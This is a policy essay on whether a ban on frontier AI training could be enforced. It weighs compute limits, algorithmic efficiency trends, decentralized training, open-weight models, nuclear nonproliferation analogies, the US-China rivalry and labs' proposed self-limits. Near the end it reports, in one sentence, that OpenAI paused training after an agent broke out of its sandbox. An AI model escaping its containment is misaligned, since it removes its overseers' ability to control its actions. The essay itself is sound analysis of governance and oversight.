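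To deal with this, MIRI's draft also bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An owner who obeyed that rule would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But police would have to find people who broke it, and looking for groups of 100 chips is much more like looking for cannabis farms than inspecting a chip factory.

So the strictest limit is the hardest to enforce, but breaking it does the least harm. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and neither was a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. If one needed 10²⁷ FLOP today, a limit of 10²⁴ would leave a thousandfold margin for cheating and better algorithms.

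### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. For several years, the usual estimate was that this requirement falls about threefold each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found roughly the same rate using the falling prices of open models. Newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new low for the compute needed to reach a given capability level. It found a yearly gain of 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how one averages the trends, and forecasts about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

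In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend.

If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a hundredfold reduction takes 2 ÷ log₁₀(r) years:

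| Yearly gain | Source of the figure | Years to a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 4.2 |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 |
| 20× | MIRI's expected rate | 1.5 |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 |

Suppose a dangerous training run needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, or 100,000 chips for ten months. If the number of chips needed falls tenfold a year, 10,000 would be enough after one year and 1,000 after two. If it falls threefold a year, the same reductions would take about two years and four years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts keep lowering the legal limit to compensate. That would keep the limit up to date, but inspectors would have to find smaller sites each time it was lowered.

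These rates may not hold under a ban. MIRI's figure measures how little compute others need to match what a leading lab has already done. One way to match it is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. The first superintelligence couldn't be distilled from an existing one, so the compute needed to build it would probably fall more slowly than the compute needed to match current models.

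Researchers also dispute how much of the measured progress depends on large amounts of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. In small experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continues, the advantage at 10²³ FLOP is more than 20,000-fold. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for most of the gain, so much of the apparently steady progress may come from a couple of old ideas that helped more as developers used more chips.

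If this is right, a ban on large runs would also slow the efficiency gains that could undermine it. But the evidence is thin. Epoch AI points out that the result extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data matters a lot too. The finding is also less reassuring than it might seem, because a group with 100 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where scale-dependent gains are already very large.

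### Training on scattered chips

An illegal project might avoid the need for a large site by using decentralized training, in which chips in many places train one model. The main obstacle is communication, since chips in a data center constantly exchange updates over very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with ordinary methods and home internet connections, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years. Newer methods let each site work alone for up to 500 steps before sharing results, with a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of sites, and a rough extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data center.

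The largest decentralized training runs at the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what frontier models used. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* (2026) reported a larger run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model and was open to anyone who wanted to help. In July, Astral Codex Ten still put the record at about a thousandth of frontier scale, and that run used data-center chips rather than home computers.

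Decentralized training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. If a ban froze the frontier and decentralized runs somehow kept growing at the old rate, they would catch up in 2.3 years. Epoch AI doubts that they can sustain that rate and doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade. Judging by the largest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network, it thinks they have room to grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

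These networks could still break a low limit without reaching the frontier. The largest one Epoch AI found performs about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days and 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over four months. Police can easily join a network that recruits strangers, so enforcement would be difficult mainly if the participants already trust one another or a government protects them.

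Ordinary consumer devices are much less of a threat for now. The AI Futures Project's Plan A estimates that training a frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten, and nobody could use that many in secret. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut that share to 0.05 to 0.1 percent, which would be easier to use secretly. Plan A calls for redesigning or rationing consumer chips if production seemed likely to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

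### Models that are already public

Open-source advocates argue that all this effort comes too late because the code and many of the weights are already public. In *You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics* (2026), guillermopower writes that "a file on the internet cannot be unshared" and cites the US action against Anthropic as an example. Sixteen days after the government forced the company to withdraw its best models, the Chinese lab Zhipu reported that its latest model was nearly as good as those models at finding security bugs. Zhipu usually releases its weights, so anyone might soon be able to download a model with that ability.

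The argument that bans would fail is right about copying. Once thousands of people have a model's weights, no government can recover every copy, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Weights are harder to ban than alcohol in this respect, because people can keep copying them without using them up.

Zhipu had to train a new model before it could give one away. Astral Codex Ten says the latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and that the Chinese government could stop the few Chinese companies that make most of them. Plan A would ban new open-weight models after 2030 but wouldn't involve searching anyone's computer for old ones. The Zhipu example shows that one country can't suppress a capability alone, which most advocates of a ban already accept.

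A ban that began now would still leave very capable models publicly available. In Raschka's December 2026 comparison, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by about three months, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, trails them by about six. A ban could stop the release of newer open models, but anyone who wanted to build something more dangerous would start with models close to the current frontier.

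Improving an existing model also takes less compute than training one from scratch, so MIRI's draft sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for this additional training. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about six months, so a group small enough to escape monitoring could do a meaningful amount of training on a downloaded model.

### Would a ban produce more potent AI?

The iron law of prohibition comes up, though not by name, in the comments on *Ethical Design Patterns*, a LessWrong essay. One commenter argues that building an AI today takes a "supercritical pile of GPUs", which is costly and as noticeable as uranium, so governments should take the hardware away before better software makes it unnecessary. Another replies that this would increase the pressure to improve the software, just as drug prohibition led growers to breed much stronger cannabis. The second commenter thinks the big labs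 neglect some efficient methods because they have so many chips, and that a ban would shift the work to small groups around the world who build on open-weight models and are much harder to identify.

The best evidence for this worry comes from Barnett (2025), a supporter of a ban who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* lists 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimates the compute behind each. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that scarcity could plausibly push researchers toward methods that need less compute, which is what the drug-war comparison predicts.

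The study probably understates how much compute an innovation requires, because it counts only the experiments in the published papers and leaves out failures and later tests at larger scale. The requirements are also rising, and if the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is more encouraging for advocates of a ban. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

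The comparison with drugs is weaker on incentives. While alcohol was legal, brewers had little reason to pack more of it into each barrel. AI labs already have a strong reason to save compute, because every saving lets them train a better model on the same chips. A ban would add some pressure to save it, but would also take away most of the money and many of the researchers. The most likely result is less research overall, with a larger share devoted to small-scale methods. But AI would be harder to control than drugs in one way, because a better algorithm needs to be discovered only once before anyone can copy it, while smugglers have to get every shipment of a stronger drug past the police.

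Advocates of a ban reply that the research should be banned too. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal for a private person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. They would also ban the research because they expect that people under that limit could still study existing models and find algorithms efficient enough to evade monitoring. Scher and colleagues would likewise prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

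Such a ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, and it would also restrict liberty. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* accepts that governments can easily restrict hardware, but argues that regulating algorithms would mean threatening researchers with arrest for sharing papers or code, which it considers neither legally nor politically feasible in the US. Some of the work would be easy to see, since the leading labs are known and researchers publish, go to conferences and change jobs. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would rely on interviews, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of where researchers work. But a few people with eight chips would leave inspectors almost nothing to find, and catching them would take informants and luck, as it does with drugs.

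A research ban could be useful even if it didn't stop everyone, because it only has to slow progress. If it reduced the yearly efficiency gain from tenfold to twofold, cutting the compute requirement a hundredfold would take more than six years instead of two. Nobody has measured whether a ban would slow progress nearly that much, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future research.

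## Nuclear weapons and other technologies that states have limited

Advocates of an AI ban usually cite nuclear weapons as an example of controls slowing a technology's spread without stopping it. Governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons for nearly sixty years. Some countries cheated and a black market appeared, but far fewer countries have them than American leaders once feared.

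### How nonproliferation works

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is a bargain between two groups of states. The five that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but they promised not to help others get them and to negotiate toward disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

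The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance mainly by tracking fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Making this material is the hardest part of building a bomb. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. Most nuclear power plants use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. Member states declare their stocks, and inspectors weigh and sample the material, install cameras and seals, and look for discrepancies. They aim to detect any diversion before it reaches a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb.

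This accounting covers only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a treaty member, had been running a secret enrichment program alongside its declared sites. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol, which states can refuse to adopt. It gives inspectors wider access and lets them collect dust samples, in which microscopic particles can reveal enrichment.

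The main exporters also coordinate their sales. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules on what members may sell and to whom. The IAEA cannot force a cheating state to stop, but it can report the state to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognized nuclear powers has a veto.

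### Nine nuclear states, and a black market

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who surveyed cases of technological restraint, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

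The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. The United States also promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, which reduced their need for their own bombs, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programs. A state that gives up frontier AI would want comparable protection against rivals that might cheat.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that the plutonium it had declared did not match the samples they took. It withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had fourteen years' warning but failed to stop it.

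A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran the best-known nuclear black market. In the 1970s he worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb program. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made parts, and front companies in Dubai shipped them. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons program that December. Khan confessed on television in 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

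Critics of an AI ban can point out that this network operated for more than a decade despite some of the strictest export controls in the world. But its known customers were governments, and Libya never got a bomb even though it bought equipment and a weapon design. The network's history supports the view that a hostile state is a bigger threat to an AI ban than organized crime is.

### Are chips like uranium?

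Most of these controls have an equivalent in the proposals for AI:

| Nuclear controls | Equivalent for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fissile material | Limits on AI chips | A bomb still needs kilograms of material after eighty years of better designs, while the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling |
| Inspection of enrichment plants | Inspection of chip factories | A centrifuge plant is much easier to build and hide than a modern fab |
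| Weighing and sampling material | Counting chips and checking what they run | Enrichment leaves traces in dust, while a finished computation may leave none |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Export controls on chips and chipmaking machines | Fewer countries need to cooperate, but China is building its own supply chain |
| Civilian nuclear power | Existing AI services | Ordinary reactor fuel can't be used directly in a bomb, while a chip that runs a legal model can help train an illegal one |

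The comparison with nuclear weapons supports advocates of a ban on controlling production, but it supports critics on almost everything that happens afterward. The most important difference is that the number of chips needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a bomb could be made. It has not had to lower that amount tenfold every year, but an AI inspectorate might have to lower its limit on chips at something like that rate.

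A specialist in AI computing who helped advise the US government on chip export controls objects that AI chips have too many uses to be controlled like uranium. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, and inspectors can make sure it goes to power plants without monitoring electricity users. AI chips are general-purpose, so strict control would intrude on the privacy and freedom of the people and businesses that use them. The specialist spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

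Advocates can reply that inspectors would mostly need to distinguish training from ordinary use, and wouldn't have to read people's chatbot conversations. A limit of eight or sixteen H100 chips would affect few private individuals, since exceeding even the lower limit would take nine chips, which would cost at least $270,000. This reply holds only while dangerous training runs need far more computing power than consumers own.

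Nonproliferation let the leading nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI ban would require the leading countries to stop, so arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the two countries to destroy an entire class of missiles, 2,692 in all. To check that production had ended, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. So rival powers can agree to intrusive inspections of sensitive industries.

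Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up missiles they could do without, and both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. Nuclear weapons earn their owners no revenue, while AI companies and their investors would lose a great deal of money if frontier development stopped. But nobody has a superintelligence yet, and a government may find it easier not to build something than to dismantle it.

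Software is also much easier to copy than uranium. Khan's network sold designs that anyone could copy, but its customers still had to make the fissile material. An AI algorithm is like a bomb design, because a developer still needs chips to turn it into a model. A trained model's weights are more like a finished bomb that people can duplicate for free. Nonproliferation is therefore a reasonable precedent for preventing new training runs but a poor one for recovering a leaked model.

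### Other cases of restraint

Maas's survey includes many weapons that states considered but did not build, or soon abandoned. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust" even though an attempted treaty ban failed. Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was planned but never built. A treaty ended the weather-control programs of the Vietnam War era. Japan's Tokugawa shogunate restricted firearms for about 250 years.

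Human cloning is a civilian example. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned cloning people, and no one has produced a confirmed human clone. Cloning needs a laboratory rather than a giant factory, so control of a supply chain can't explain the lack of clones. But the bans may not be the only reason, since there is little demand and cloning often fails in animals. Gene editing of embryos, by contrast, has produced babies. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first, and a court sent him to prison the next year. Advocates of banning frontier AI would need a stricter result, because they think even one illegal superintelligence would be intolerable, while a few illegal births are not.

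A ban can succeed despite a black market, as the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out these refrigerants and propellants, which damage the ozone layer. Smugglers brought large amounts into the US in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making CFC-11 again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The ozone layer is still recovering, because the damage depends on total emissions and manufacturers found substitutes. Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would have no equivalent to air sampling that could reveal a hidden project anywhere in the world.

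The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest counterexample. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then expanded its secret program until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that supposedly did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted to the program only in 1992. The convention had no inspections, so its failure is weaker evidence against a ban that includes them. But it shows that a major power may sign a treaty with no intention of obeying it, and that civilian facilities make good cover. A data center that openly serves older models could similarly provide cover for a secret training run.

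It is hard to work out a success rate from these cases because of how people choose them. Maas argues that historians notice weapons that states built and forget projects that states dropped, which makes restraint look rarer than it is. Other biases make restraint look more successful than it is. A list of abandoned technologies tends to include some that were impractical or that few people wanted, such as nuclear-powered aircraft. Such lists also miss secret violations. A list drawn up in 1985 could have counted the biological weapons treaty as a success, because the Soviet Union's secret weapons program had not yet been confirmed.

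Even a fair count would be weak evidence about AI unless the cases resembled it. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing during that time, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker for AI. Germany's nuclear phase-out shows that a country can give up something profitable. Its reactors supplied about a fifth of its electricity before the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the last ones closed in 2023. But Germany could keep buying electricity from neighbors that still had reactors, and it did not need other countries to close theirs.

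### The 2023 debate and the cost to liberty

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, held a week-long debate on pausing AI. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a realistic pause would leave out some important countries. She predicted that safety-minded countries would fall behind, the least cautious researchers would move abroad, and illegal labs would rent chips in places where training was still legal. The last prediction is plausible because Chinese companies have used foreign data centers, although the US has since moved to restrict this practice.

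Belrose also warned that chips would keep improving during a pause. If performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, chips at the end of a ten-year pause would deliver 16 times as much for the same price, and AI could then advance dangerously fast. A ban that tracked new chips would let governments release them gradually, but only if they could resist the pressure to lift the limits all at once.

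Belrose opposed even a fully global pause because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote MIRI's draft) developed that concern, warning that under an indefinite pause a temporary emergency power might become permanent, especially if cheaper hardware kept giving the authorities a reason to extend it.

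David Manheim, who favors a negotiated moratorium, agreed with the critics that a unilateral halt would help the least responsible developers. He also thought that nobody could yet monitor or enforce an immediate pause. He proposed instead that every country pass a law banning systems larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed them. Experts could relax the rules for each type of system once they agreed it was safe. The deadline passed without such a body, and developers have since built far more capable models.

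Nuclear history gives limited support to the fear that enforcing an AI ban would lead to tyranny. The IAEA has only a few thousand employees and no police, and people complain more often that it is too weak than that it is too powerful. But the IAEA could not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, so advocates of a ban can't promise that an AI agency would be both as unobtrusive as the IAEA and able to prevent every violation. An agency that did better would need more intrusive powers or much stronger backing from the major states.

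Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports building the ability to slow AI down but also worries about concentrated power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), he adds that halting development is simpler than deciding when it may resume. An international body that judged whether a new system was safe might need to see its algorithms, in which case countries would have to share secrets with their rivals. A permanent ban would avoid that problem, but most supporters of a pause want to build advanced AI eventually.

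### China and countries outside an agreement

The most common political objection to a ban is that it would give China the lead in AI. Marc Andreessen made this argument in 2023, and some people who take AI risk seriously make it too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He has a commercial interest in whether AI is banned, but he wants governments to control the pace of development, and he proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls in place.

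The objection is strong against a ban that only the US adopts. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei's essay as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A pause of a few years would be several times longer than that lead, so Chinese models would move ahead unless Chinese progress slowed as well.

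Most detailed proposals for a ban therefore depend on an agreement between the US and China, and the objection becomes a prediction that China would refuse or cheat. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, responds in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He proposes that the US immediately pause AI research to show China it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far more time than the American lead could provide.

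The opening pause is the weak point, because the US could lose its lead during long negotiations before it learned whether China would agree. A conditional offer, in which both countries stopped on the same date, would reduce that risk but send a weaker signal. Contact between the governments has started at a much lower level. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the US has room to take reasonable precautions in the meantime, and agrees with Amodei that it has an adequate lead and other ways to slow China down.

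An agreement between the two leaders would not bind countries that refused to join. In a 2023 TIME essay, *Pausing AI developments isn’t enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down all large training runs, including their own and their militaries', track every GPU sold, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk of large training runs.

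States have used force against nuclear programs. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. After the 1981 attack, Iraq put its effort into a secret enrichment program that inspectors discovered a decade later. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. The threat of an airstrike might deter a small state with one large data center, but it is much less believable against nuclear powers such as China, Russia or the US, and useless against a site nobody has found. Limiting frontier AI would therefore still require an agreement among the major powers, which force could support.

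### The labs' proposals for shared limits

By late 2026 the leading labs were publicly discussing limits on their own work. OpenAI had already suggested an international body that could slow AI development, and Anthropic had called for the option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, went further in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

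Under their plan, labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, the penalty or who would check compliance. OpenAI said it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of its sandbox. It described the competitive disadvantage as real, which is why a voluntary limit may not last.

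OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own results. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) warns that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model more capable through that later stage. Perplexity is also hard to check without access to the model, whereas inspectors can count chips without that access, much as the IAEA can weigh uranium without seeing a bomb design.

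Amodei's proposals come closer to nuclear inspection. He wants the law to require AI companies to admit outside evaluators with roughly the access of employees, like the inspectors who lived at Votkinsk. He also wants it to let the government block unsafe training. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers very substantial. Using a model, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.
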